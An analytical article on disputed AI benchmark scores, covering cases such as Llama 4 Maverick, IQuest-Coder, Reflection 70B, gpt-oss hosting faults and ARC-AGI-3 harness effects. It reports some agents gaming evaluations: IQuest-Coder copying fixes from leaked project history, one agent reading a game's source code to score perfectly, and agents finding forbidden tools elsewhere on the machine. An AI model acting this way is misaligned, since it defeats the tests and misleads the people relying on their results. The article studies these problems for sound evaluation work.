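Developers can no longer overstate their best models' ARC-AGI-1 scores by much. ARC Prize's *Results* table lists 98.5% for GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and several versions of Gemini 4, all tested in October and November 2026.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's case also involved two versions of one model, but both existed on launch day. LMArena is a public ranking in which people see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. A formula from chess turns the votes into ratings. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. Its announcement, reproduced in Willison's *Llama 4*, reported a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which was enough for second place.

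The downloadable version was a different one. It ranked 32nd once LMArena added it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked above it.

The fall of 30 places makes the difference look somewhat larger than it was. Under the rating formula, a model that leads another by d points is expected to win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests. A 10-point lead means an expected win rate of 51.4%, so models that users can hardly tell apart can be many places apart in a crowded ranking. The Decoder also noted that the differences between neighboring models were often marginal.

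LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests to show what voters had liked. The experimental version gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that this version was customized to please human voters. LMArena also changed its rules on what developers may submit. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with many variants, and that this one was optimized for chat and also happened to do well on LMArena.

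Meta labeled the score in its announcement, so an attentive reader could have known that it belonged to another version. But the label appeared in a sentence praising Maverick's value for money, and nobody could buy or download the version that earned the score.

Meta's LMArena rating may also have benefited from selection. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of LMArena, found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there before the release. If all 27 were equally good, the best rating would overstate their true level by about two standard errors on average, which could hardly explain a fall to 32nd place.

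Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that Llama 4's benchmark results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks", as Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* reported. If so, the scores in Meta's launch table did not all come from one model. At the time of the release, Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI work, had blamed outsiders' lower results on differences between cloud hosts, according to Particle's *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*.

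LeCun was in a position to know, but he did not lead the Llama 4 team and had fallen out with the company, as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* shows. His account only confirms what LMArena had already established about the LMArena score, and for the other benchmarks it is the word of one senior insider, without figures showing which scores came from which version.

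### IQuest-Coder

In January 2026 the Chinese developer IQuest Lab released the coding model IQuest-Coder and reported that it solved 81.4% of the problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. For each problem, the model gets a copy of a real software project from before a bug was fixed and has to write the fix.

Outsiders who read the transcripts of IQuest-Coder's SWE-bench test found the model copying solutions from the software projects' records of past changes. In the copies IQuest used, these records included changes made after the bug, among them the real fix, so a model that listed a project's history could find it. The maintainers of SWE-bench had already fixed this problem in newer copies of the test, but IQuest had used older ones.

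IQuest reran the test with the updated copies and lowered its score to 76.2%. The 5.2-point drop equals 26 of the 500 problems. The number of answers the model copied may differ from 26, because it may have looked up some that it could have solved anyway, and its results vary from run to run.

Of the five disputes, this one had the clearest resolution. Outsiders identified a specific fault that anyone could check in the transcripts, and IQuest published a corrected score within days, though it measured that score itself.

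### Reflection 70B

In early September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran the startup HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as "the world's top open-source model". It was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with further training meant to make it check its answers before giving them. Sahil Chaudhary, the founder of Glaive AI, had supplied the training data and the benchmark scores.

Within a day or two, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had tested the public version on MMLU. VentureBeat's *New open source AI leader Reflection 70B's performance questioned, accused of fraud* (2024) reports that this version scored the same as the older Llama 3 70B and well below the model Shumer said he had improved. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and gave Artificial Analysis access to a private version. The private version scored higher, but below what Shumer had claimed, and Artificial Analysis could not verify which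 model it was testing. Chaudhary then admitted being unable to reproduce the scores.

Nearly a month after the launch, Chaudhary published a post-mortem along with the model, its training data and the test software. He had found that a bug in how the software handled responses from an outside service had inflated some scores. The table compares the two sets of figures in VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024). The last column accounts for the number of questions in each test.

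| Benchmark | Announced | Chaudhary's rerun | Change in points | Larger than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 79.7% | 70.8% | −8.9 | Yes |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.2% | 95.22% | −4.0 | Yes |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.13% | 87.63% | −2.5 | Unclear |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 91% | 89.02% | −2.0 | No |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 55.3% | 55.6% | +0.3 | No |
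| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 89.9% | 90.94% | +1.0 | Probably |

Chaudhary said he had reproduced all but two of the original scores. Yuchen Jin, whose company had worked to host the model, objected that at least four had changed. Both counts are defensible. Four scores fell by 2 points or more, but only the two mathematics scores, which Chaudhary blamed on the bug, clearly fell by more than chance would explain. The drop on HumanEval, for example, amounts to about three of its 164 problems.

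However, the bug doesn't explain the gap Artificial Analysis had found on MMLU, because the rerun's MMLU score was slightly higher than the original claim. The only explanation offered for that gap was the faulty upload, but a second upload still performed significantly worse than the private version, according to The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024).

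Users also found signs that the private version was sometimes passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chaudhary denied this and said Reflection itself could reproduce some of the odd responses. A Reddit user replied that a month was long enough to train a new model that behaved this way. The October files therefore can't prove what people were using in September.

Shumer conceded that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported". His admission confirms that the claim was wrong, but doesn't establish whether a bug and a botched upload fully explain the discrepancy. At the time, Nvidia researcher Jim Fan pointed out that developers can easily raise scores on such tests by training on reworded questions, and recommended LMArena's blind votes instead. Seven months later, Meta's experimental Maverick did well in those votes.

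### Qwen3 on ARC-AGI-1

In July 2025 Alibaba released an updated version of its largest Qwen3 model and reported a score of 41.8% on ARC-AGI-1. The model scored 11% when ARC Prize tested it on unpublished tasks. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, wrote on X that ARC Prize could not reproduce Alibaba's score on the public tasks either, and that the model did about as well as others of its type.

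The gap of about minus 31 points is far larger than chance would explain on 100 tasks. It is also larger than o3's gap on FrontierMath, and anyone could download the model involved.

Chollet's remark about the public tasks suggests that the gap didn't arise because the model had learned their solutions, which are on the internet, in training. If it had, ARC Prize should have got a high score on the public tasks and a low one only on the unpublished ones, but both were low. Alibaba more likely used a different prompt, a different way of reading the model's answers, more attempts per task or a different version of the model, or it may have made a mistake. A better prompt would mean that the model can score about 42% and that ARC Prize's result is too low, while a mistake would mean that Alibaba's claim was false. An outsider can't tell which explanation is right without Alibaba's full test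 set-up.

### Wrong numbers and unavailable models

These cases differ in whether the developer's number was wrong. IQuest-Coder did not score 81.4% under the rules of the test, and Reflection 70B did not score 99.2% on school mathematics, so those claims were misstatements, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Nobody has disproved that o3 solved a quarter of the problems in OpenAI's run, or that voters gave Meta's experimental model its rating. The problem with those two numbers was that readers could easily take them as descriptions of the product.

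A misstated score and an accurate score from an unreleased version affect customers in much the same way. But someone estimating what a company's models can do should discard and replace the misstated score, and can use the accurate one as evidence of what the developer has built and, often, of what it will sell next.

The cases also include fewer clear shortfalls than they first appear to. For IQuest-Coder and the Reflection mathematics scores, the lower number came from the developer's side. Outsiders tested different versions of o3 and Maverick from the ones the developers had scored. Only for o3-mini and Qwen3 did outsiders come close to repeating the developer's test on the same model, and the cause of the lower score is uncertain in both cases.

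| Case | Developer's claim | Later score | Who found the problem | Cause | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, FrontierMath | Over 25% | About 10% | Epoch AI | Different model, probably more computing; different problems | Accurate as far as is known, but not available to users |
| o3-mini, FrontierMath | 32% | 11% | Epoch AI | Probably more computing or a better harness | Accurate as far as is known, but not available to users |
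| Llama 4 Maverick, LMArena | 1417 (2nd place) | 32nd place | LMArena and its users | Version tuned for human voters | Accurate and labeled, but not available to users |
| IQuest-Coder, SWE-bench Verified | 81.4% | 76.2% | Outside readers of its transcripts | Solutions left in the test environment | Misstatement, corrected |
| Reflection 70B, MATH | 79.7% | 70.8% | Chaudhary, after outsiders' complaints | Bug in the scoring software | Misstatement, admitted |
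| Reflection 70B, MMLU | 89.9% | Same as Llama 3 70B | Artificial Analysis | Faulty upload, according to Shumer | Unresolved |
| Qwen3, ARC-AGI-1 | 41.8% | 11% | ARC Prize | Unknown | Unresolved |

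## When does a low outside score reflect the test set-up rather than the model?

An outside test can also give a low score because its set-up prevents a released model from performing as well as it can. The best evidence of this is that the same public model reaches the developer's score once testers fix the suspected fault. Testers have shown this with gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two OpenAI models that anyone can download. For most other models, the evidence is weaker, either a higher score from a different set-up or a fault visible in the logs.

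### Hosting faults

gpt-oss-120b is too large for most people's computers, so they rent access to it from a hosting company. In August 2025 Artificial Analysis tested the model through 11 hosts on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems in mathematics, with reasoning set to high and 32 runs per host. OpenAI's published score for this setting, in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), was 92.5%. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reported the hosts' median scores and an update on August 20, after some of them had made repairs.

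| Host | First result | August 20 | Cause of the low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six hosts, including Cerebras and Fireworks | 93.3% | 93.3% | – |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% | Unknown, but only one question lower |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% | A fault that Groq fixed |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% | Unknown |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% | Outdated software |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | Not listed | Probably deliberate compression |

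A Microsoft employee explained that Azure's old software ignored the reasoning setting, so every request ran at medium. OpenAI's published score at medium is 80.0%, so a tester who checked the neighboring column of OpenAI's table could have guessed the problem.

CompactifAI's 36.7% has a different kind of cause, which is that the model tested was a compressed version of OpenAI's. The company sells compressed versions of open models, which cost less to run, and advertises that they "retain original accuracy". The score is a good reason to doubt that claim, but it is not evidence against OpenAI's 92.5%, because OpenAI did not release the compressed version.

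Epoch AI later found that Amazon's service performed the same at all three reasoning levels when reached through OpenRouter, an intermediary, because the setting did not get through. A similar fault would explain Amazon's 80.0%, but the service may have had a different problem in August.

Epoch AI found more ways for a host to lower a score when it ran several open models on GPQA Diamond. Some hosts rejected requests that came too quickly, returned empty or cut-off answers, or allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. A tester who marks these failures as wrong answers is partly measuring the host. The hosts also did noticeably worse with GLM-4.6, then a new model, than with established ones. Hosts usually fix such bugs over time, so outside scores are most likely to be too low in the first days after a release, when interest is greatest.

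### Missing tools

Outside scores for the gpt-oss models fell further short on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI reported 62.4% for gpt-oss-120b. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page from a company that tests AI models, lists 33.6%, and an entry on the benchmark's own leaderboard lists 26%. The benchmark has 500 problems, so neither gap could be due to chance.

*In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) reports that, in the logs behind the leaderboard entry, the model called a tool named apply_patch 860 times, although the harness had no such tool. OpenAI had trained the model to edit files with apply_patch, but had not published the full set of tools or the harness behind its scores.

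To find the other missing tools, Mavrin gave the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, 651 pieces of reasoning from old logs, with no tools defined, and recorded which tools it tried to call. Mavrin also asked it to list its tools. It named more than 170, most of which it had made up, so Mavrin kept only those it both described and called. They included tools for listing folders, searching, and opening files.

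The message format also caused trouble. OpenAI trained the models on its own format, Harmony, which most hosting software translates into a more common one. *ReCUBE* (2026), a paper on a different programming benchmark, reports about 25 format errors per task when gpt-oss-20b ran in mini-SWE-agent, a simple and widely used harness. Mavrin built a harness that uses Harmony directly. Even then, the model called its tools reliably only after Mavrin moved their definitions from the place OpenAI's documentation recommends to another part of the prompt.

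| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | Mavrin | Mavrin's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high reasoning | 60.7% | 60.4% | 56.2–64.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, medium reasoning | 53.2% | 53.3% | 49.3–57.7% |
| AIME 2025 with tools, medium reasoning | 90.4% | 91.7% | 87.5–95.0% |

These scores match OpenAI's. At high reasoning, though, Mavrin restarted any attempt that exceeded the model's memory until the model gave a final answer, which may have been more generous than OpenAI's procedure. Mavrin also changed the tools and the format together, so the scores don't show how much each contributed.

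Mavrin did not rerun the larger model, but Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues at Amazon (2026) did. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, they reproduced OpenAI's score for gpt-oss-20b and exceeded its score for gpt-oss-120b. The outside scores of 26% and 33.6% were therefore far below what the public model could do.

### Harnesses that suit some models better than others

GPT-5.1's lower outside score is harder to explain. OpenAI reported 76.3% on SWE-bench Verified in *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025), while Epoch AI's *GPT-5.1* page gives 68%. The difference is about four standard errors. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 problems because they don't run reliably on its computers, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, but this can't account for much of the difference. Even if GPT-5.1 had solved all 16 in OpenAI's test, its score on the other 484 would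 have been 75.5%.

Epoch's access to the model also probably wasn't faulty, because its score of 88% on GPQA Diamond nearly matched OpenAI's 88.1%. Epoch's programming test doesn't always give low scores, either. Epoch AI's *GPT-5* page lists 74% for the previous model, which falls between OpenAI's two figures of 72.8% on all 500 problems and 74.9% on 477.

The harness is therefore the most likely cause, though the exact fault is unclear. OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 with new tools for editing files and running commands, and Epoch added them only in February 2026, for later models. But OpenAI got its 76.3% with an older style of editing tool, so the lack of the new tools can't fully explain Epoch's lower score. Vals AI got 69.8% with a harness that offers only a command line. Neither Epoch's result nor Vals AI's shows that customers could get 76.3% from GPT-5.1.

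The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, ran a more direct test on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares a generic command-line harness with Codex, OpenAI's own programming tool.

| Model | Generic harness | Codex | OpenAI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
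| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

Switching to Codex closed more than half of the gap for GPT-5.4, about three quarters for mini and nearly all of it for nano. The remaining gaps of 3 to 4 points for the two larger models are close to the most that chance could explain, and OpenAI's figures could also be slightly too high. The public copies of SWE-Bench Pro have the same leak as IQuest-Coder's test, so CAIS removed the projects' later history and blocked access to GitHub. Gupta and colleagues estimate that the leak raises affected models' scores by up to 6.9%.

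A developer's own harness does not always raise the score. CAIS measured Claude Opus 4.6 at 56.7% with the generic harness, while Anthropic had reported 53.4%. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither tool beat METR's default harnesses on the length of task that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 could complete. In Vals AI's tests, GPT-5.5 solved 82.6% of SWE-bench Verified with the command line alone and 76.4% with Codex. The Codex runs took less than two minutes per problem, compared with seven for the command-line runs, so the model may have done less work in them.

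Gupta and colleagues explain why the same harness can help some models and hinder others. Telling Claude models to make at least 50 tool calls got them to check their work more, but the same instruction led Gemini and Grok models to make empty calls until they reached 50. Line numbers in files help most models but hinder Grok. With small adjustments of this kind for each model family, their harness matched or exceeded the published score in 61 of 66 model-benchmark pairs. Four of the five misses were on SWE-Bench Pro, where the leak may have inflated the published scores.

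They counted a match whenever the published score fell inside the 95% interval around their own score. This standard is fairly strict on SWE-bench Verified, where they ran 2,500 attempts per model and the interval is about 2 points either way. It is looser on Terminal-Bench 2, where 445 attempts give an interval of 4 or 5 points. Even so, the result suggests that a large shortfall on a programming test is more likely to come from the outsider's harness than from a false claim by the developer.

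The gap persists on newer tests. OpenAI reported 88.0% for GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, according to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026), but the model scored 81% to 83% with mini-SWE-agent. On SWE-bench Verified, however, a simple harness can now cause only a small shortfall, since Claude Opus 5 scored 97% in Vals AI's test using only the command line.

### Prompts

GLM-5.2 is an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested it on three sets of high-school competition problems using a prompt that Z.ai had published. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt.

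The prompt asks for an explanation, an exact final answer and a level of confidence, each on a labeled line, but gives no mathematical advice. CAISI doesn't explain why this helps. The labels may make the answer easier for the grading software to find, in which case the lower scores would include correct answers marked wrong. Or writing an explanation may lead the model to check its work.

The three sets together have 143 problems, so the prompt added roughly 7 to 14 correct answers. With that prompt, GLM-5.2 came within 1.5 points of GPT-5.5 on all three. A tester who used a standard prompt could have reported a clear American lead in mathematics that was partly due to formatting.

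A prompt that helps one model may not help another. When OpenAI measured GPT-5's programming score, it used a short prompt that stressed checking solutions thoroughly. The company noted in *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* that the same prompt did not help o3.

### Safeguards that replace or refuse an answer

With Claude Fable 5, outsiders could not always be sure which model they were testing. Its safeguards include separate programs that screen each prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or the engineering of AI models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that in Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts, and the switch appeared only in a separate log. Testers who used Anthropic's programming interface got a refusal, unless they chose to have Opus 4.8 retry the question.

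When Fable refused a task, Artificial Analysis let Opus 4.8 answer and counted the result as Fable's. This affected about 8% of the tasks in its index, where Fable ranked first. Vals AI published two scores, one with Opus 4.8's answers and one that counted refusals as failures. Counting refusals as failures barely changed Fable's score on the overall Vals index, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but lowered its GPQA Diamond score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank on that test from 2nd to 94th. If Fable was about 93% accurate on the GPQA Diamond questions it answered, it must have refused about 40% of them.

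Neither GPQA score measures Fable's knowledge of science, because the higher one includes many answers from Opus 4.8 and the lower one counts blocked questions as wrong. The lower score is still useful to customers who have not turned on the fallback, since they would get no answer to those questions either.

Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, tried to separate the two models' results. Fable's safeguards had interrupted about 35% of the tasks. On the tasks that Fable completed alone, it passed 22.8%, against 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. This is the fairest way to compare the models' abilities, if every model's score covers the same remaining tasks. But it leaves out most of the science tasks, so the results can't be compared with a developer's score on the full benchmark.

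ARC Prize declined to run its private tests because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days. ARC Prize has since tested Fable 5.2. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models with these outer safeguards turned off, an option most outsiders lack.

### Checks to make before calling a claim unreproducible

A tester who gets a low score can rule out most of these causes in six steps. The order matters because a fault at an early step would spoil every later one.

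1. Confirm the model version. This includes the host, any compression and the reasoning level, as well as the name. With a model like Fable 5, it also means searching the logs for answers from a substitute.
2. Reproduce an easy published score. A short question-and-answer test is cheap, has few settings, and would have exposed Azure's fault.
3. Copy the settings the developer disclosed, including the prompt, tools, token limit and any omitted problems. If the developer withheld its harness, try one built for that family of models.
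4. Repeat the runs. Gupta and colleagues ran every benchmark five times, and Artificial Analysis ran AIME 32 times per host because one question is worth more than 3 points.
5. Read the failures. Refusals, cut-off answers, host errors and calls to missing tools all look like wrong answers in a total. When Epoch AI tests models for its public results, it reruns failed requests until almost none remain.
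6. Ask the developer and the host. Microsoft's explanation settled the Azure case, and OpenAI's confirmed that the released o3 differed from the preview.

If the gap remains after all six, the tester can fairly call the claim unreproducible. The claim may still be true, since the developer may have used a harness it has not described.

These checks can also bias the results. A tester who investigates low scores but accepts high ones will correct only the errors that make a model look worse. A tester who keeps adjusting the set-up until the score reaches the published number will sometimes get there by luck. To prevent this, testers can run the same checks on every model and score each one on problems set aside in advance.

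### What an easy test cannot confirm

CAISI used the second check on GLM-5.2. It ran the model on its own servers, in a compressed form that Z.ai appears to serve to customers. Before relying on this copy, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026 to rule out configuration faults and a serious loss of performance from compression.

Both benchmarks are small, so a loss of 2 or 3 points could have gone unnoticed. They also consist of separate questions that each need only one answer. A model fixing a software bug has to call tools correctly, keep track of a long record of its own actions and finish within a budget, and a good score on GPQA Diamond doesn't guarantee that the set-up allows any of this.

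CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompt, harness and token budget. A comparison with Vals AI's results suggests the effect was larger for GLM-5.2 than for two American models.

| Model | CAISI | Vals AI | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 82.8% | −7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 82.6% | −1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 88.6% | −1.5 |

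The extra 6 points are just under two standard errors, so they may be due to chance. If they are real, about half of GLM-5.2's 12-point deficit against Opus 4.8 came from the set-up, so using one harness for every model did not make the comparison fair.

This matters for a dispute between CAISI and Z.ai over GLM-5.2's programming ability. Z.ai places the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, CAISI's private test of translating software from one programming language to another. Z.ai has no PortBench score for CAISI to reproduce, and CAISI again used a generic harness. But GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 60.7%, and a 6-point handicap would explain less than a third of that gap. CAISI is therefore probably right that GLM-5.2 is behind on this test, though perhaps by less than the scores suggest.

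## What happened on ARC-AGI-3, where outside scores fell on both sides?

In 2026, changing the harness could move a model's ARC-AGI-3 score by more than 35 points. OpenAI complained that the official harness understated its model's ability. NVIDIA and Amazon used other harnesses to get nearly perfect scores from Anthropic's model. ARC Prize, which had earlier measured the drop in score from the o3 preview to the released o3, wrote the test and ran the official evaluations.

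### Games without instructions

Each ARC-AGI-3 game takes place on a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells. The player has a few possible actions and must work out the rules and the goal by playing through increasingly hard levels.

The score depends on how efficiently the model plays. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark, defines the score for a finished level as (h/a)², where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the median for people who finished the level the first time they saw the game. A model that needs twice as many actions as the median person gets 25%, and one that doesn't finish gets 0%. Later levels count for more. A score of 30% can therefore mean a model plays a third of the games well or most of them inefficiently. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

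ARC Prize has published 25 of the games. It keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing companies' models and another 55 for its competition. A perfect score on the public games requires no intelligence, since ARC Prize released a harness that gets 100% on them by replaying a person's moves. It is unclear how the public and semi-private games compare in difficulty. The paper calls the public games easier, but ARC Prize's current testing policy calls them harder than the semi-private ones.

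The official scores came from ARC Prize's *standard harness*, which gives the model no tools. On each turn, the model receives the state of the game and replies with an action and any notes for later turns. The harness carries the reply forward, but not the private reasoning behind it. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%.

### How two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score

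GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games in July, a record at the time. The result puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game.

ARC Prize had blamed earlier low scores on the models. Its staff reviewed 160 replays and reasoning records for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and concluded that the models noticed what an action did but failed to turn this into a theory of the game, and that winning one level often didn't help with the next.

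That analysis prompted OpenAI to look at Sol's games, and OpenAI traced much of the confusion to the harness. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest messages.

OpenAI changed both settings so that Sol kept its reasoning and summarized old history instead of losing it. OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while using a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and Codex, and any developer can turn them on.

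Both runs used the same model and games, so the settings probably caused the gain. Chance probably can't account for 25 points, even though there were only 25 games. If Sol had scored either 0 or 100% on every game, the standard error of its 38.3% score would be almost 10 points, and partial scores and a fixed set of games both reduce that error.

The starting score is in some doubt. *OPINE-World* (2026), which includes an audit of public scorecards, lists 7.80% for Sol on 25 games, almost exactly Sol's official score on the semi-private set. One of the two sources may have mislabeled a set. If Sol's public score was 7.8%, OpenAI's gain was larger than it reported.

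The official score therefore understated what OpenAI's customers could get. It doesn't strictly count as a shortfall, because OpenAI published the 38.3% almost three weeks after ARC Prize's result rather than when it released the model.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* soon compared Sol's new score of 38.3% with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, but the two scores weren't comparable. Sol had played the public games with OpenAI's settings, while Opus 5 had played the semi-private games with the standard harness. Sol scored 7.8% with that harness.

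### Perfect scores with Claude Opus 5

ARC Prize had published the Opus 5 score of 30.16% five days before OpenAI's study. According to its *Claude Opus 5* (2026), ARC Prize ran the model only at "High" reasoning effort, at least one step below the maximum, because the testing window was short. More reasoning might have raised the score somewhat.

NVIDIA then connected Opus 5 to AVO, an agent system it had first used to speed up code for its chips. AVO gives the model a lasting memory and a supervisor that redirects it when it gets stuck. With AVO, Opus 5 finished all 183 levels of the public games and scored 100%. Strands Agents, Amazon's open-source toolkit for building agents, used a simpler setup that saved each game's history in a file Opus 5 could search and let the model write and run its own code. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model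 wrote 734 scripts across 25 games.

Both companies compare their result with the 30.16%. In its subtitle, NVIDIA credits AVO with taking Opus 5 from "a 30% model baseline to 100%", but it warns in the post that the two scores don't measure AVO's contribution, because the reasoning setting and test set-up also differed. NVIDIA later edited the post to clarify that it had used only the public games. Strands Agents gives no warning about the comparison and doesn't say which set of games it used, though 25 is the number of public games.

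The difference between the sets probably explains only a small part of the gain. When ARC Prize verifies an outsider's system, it accepts a difference of up to 15 points between the public and semi-private scores. Even if Opus 5 with the standard harness scored 15 points higher on the public games than on the semi-private ones, a gain of about 55 points would remain.

A more serious problem is that the builders could see the games. Anyone can play them, and ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced the release of 342 step-by-step recordings of people playing them. NVIDIA took parts of its interface from *VISTA* (2026), a harness that had already scored 100% on these games with Opus 5. Amazon's harness follows the design in *PRO-LONG* (2026), which had also been tested on the public games. Neither company reports a test on unseen games or says how many runs it made before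 the successful one.

ARC Prize has some evidence on whether such gains carry over to new games. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on the full public set. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another game. Neither game was among the three that the researchers had worked with, so the gains did transfer, but unreliably. ARC Prize instead concluded that performance on seen games doesn't transfer to unseen ones.

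### What a disclosed development record looks like

*Kepler* (Wu, 2026) gives a much fuller account of building a harness for the same games. The harness has the model write a program that predicts how a game will respond, then checks the predictions against what happens. Wu, an independent researcher, reports scores of 100% with Opus 5 and 95.97% with GPT-5.6 Sol, after 330 development and evaluation runs on the 25 public games.

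These scores were not measured under ARC Prize's rules. Wu's system could explore a game at length, write down a solution and replay it, and only the actions in the final attempt affected the score. ARC Prize counts every action from the model's first contact with a game and stops the model when it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. Several other high-scoring entries also replay recorded solutions.

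One of Wu's agents got a perfect score on a game by finding and reading the game's source code. A clean rerun scored 46.91%. Wu then tried to measure how much Kepler contributed by running six agents without it, but all six found Kepler's tools elsewhere on the computer and used them. Wu withdrew the comparison and says the harness's contribution remains unmeasured.

An elaborate harness may make little difference for Opus 5. Wu cites a project by Berman in which Anthropic's ordinary coding tool, Claude Code, scored 96.2% on the public games with an 11-line prompt. A prompt that short has little room for hints about particular games. Opus 5 apparently needed a way to run code and keep records more than it needed an elaborate harness, so AVO's memory and supervisor may have contributed little to NVIDIA's 100%.

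GPT-5.6 Sol benefited more from the choice of harness. All the scores below are for the 25 public games.

| Harness used with GPT-5.6 Sol | Score |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's standard harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's two settings | 38.3% |
| Berman's minimal coding set-up | 73.7% |
| Kepler, final attempt only | 95.97% |
| *VISTA* | 98.27% |

So OpenAI's 38.3% was also far below what Sol could reach with more help. OpenAI had changed only how Sol remembered the game, while Berman's and Wu's set-ups also let it write programs.

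Weaker models gain less from an elaborate harness, as Google's researchers found with Naptime. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) built on *VISTA* and let the model add to its own tools and instructions while playing. With a limit of 2,000 actions, the best version scored 77.5% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 38.2% with GPT-5.6 Terra, which is from the same model family as Sol.

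### Two official scores for GPT-6 Astra

The best comparison of harnesses came with GPT-6 Astra in September, because ARC Prize ran both harnesses itself on the semi-private games. It compared its standard harness with the *Provider Adapter*, which keeps Astra's private reasoning and summarizes long histories, as OpenAI had done for Sol. Neither harness gives the model extra tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the scores at six reasoning levels.

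| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize ran each combination once. With 55 games, the standard error of a score is at most about 7 points, so chance can't explain gaps of 36 to 80 points between the harnesses. Knowledge of the games can't explain them either, because OpenAI had no access to the semi-private set and the adapter's settings are not specific to ARC-AGI-3.

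Astra scored higher on the standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but the result fits OpenAI's diagnosis. A model with no hidden reasoning may work through more of the problem in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

The adapter run at maximum effort also cost less, about $17,000 compared with $26,000 for the standard harness. Across the cases where Astra solved a game with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

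OpenAI's launch table listed Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5, with a footnote explaining that Astra had used a different harness. TNW and other outlets repeated the comparison with Sol without this caveat. TNW later pointed out that the like-for-like scores were 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, a lead of 55 points. The lead is about 62 points if both models keep their reasoning, although Sol's score then comes from the public games.

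The 99.9% is also the highest of six results that average 98.3%. According to TNW, a draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6%, the same as ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. Developers can't run the semi-private games themselves, so the figure in OpenAI's table presumably came from ARC Prize. If so, the adapter score doesn't independently confirm it. The standard-harness score is 37 points below the launch score, but the model was run differently, so the gap doesn't make OpenAI's number false.

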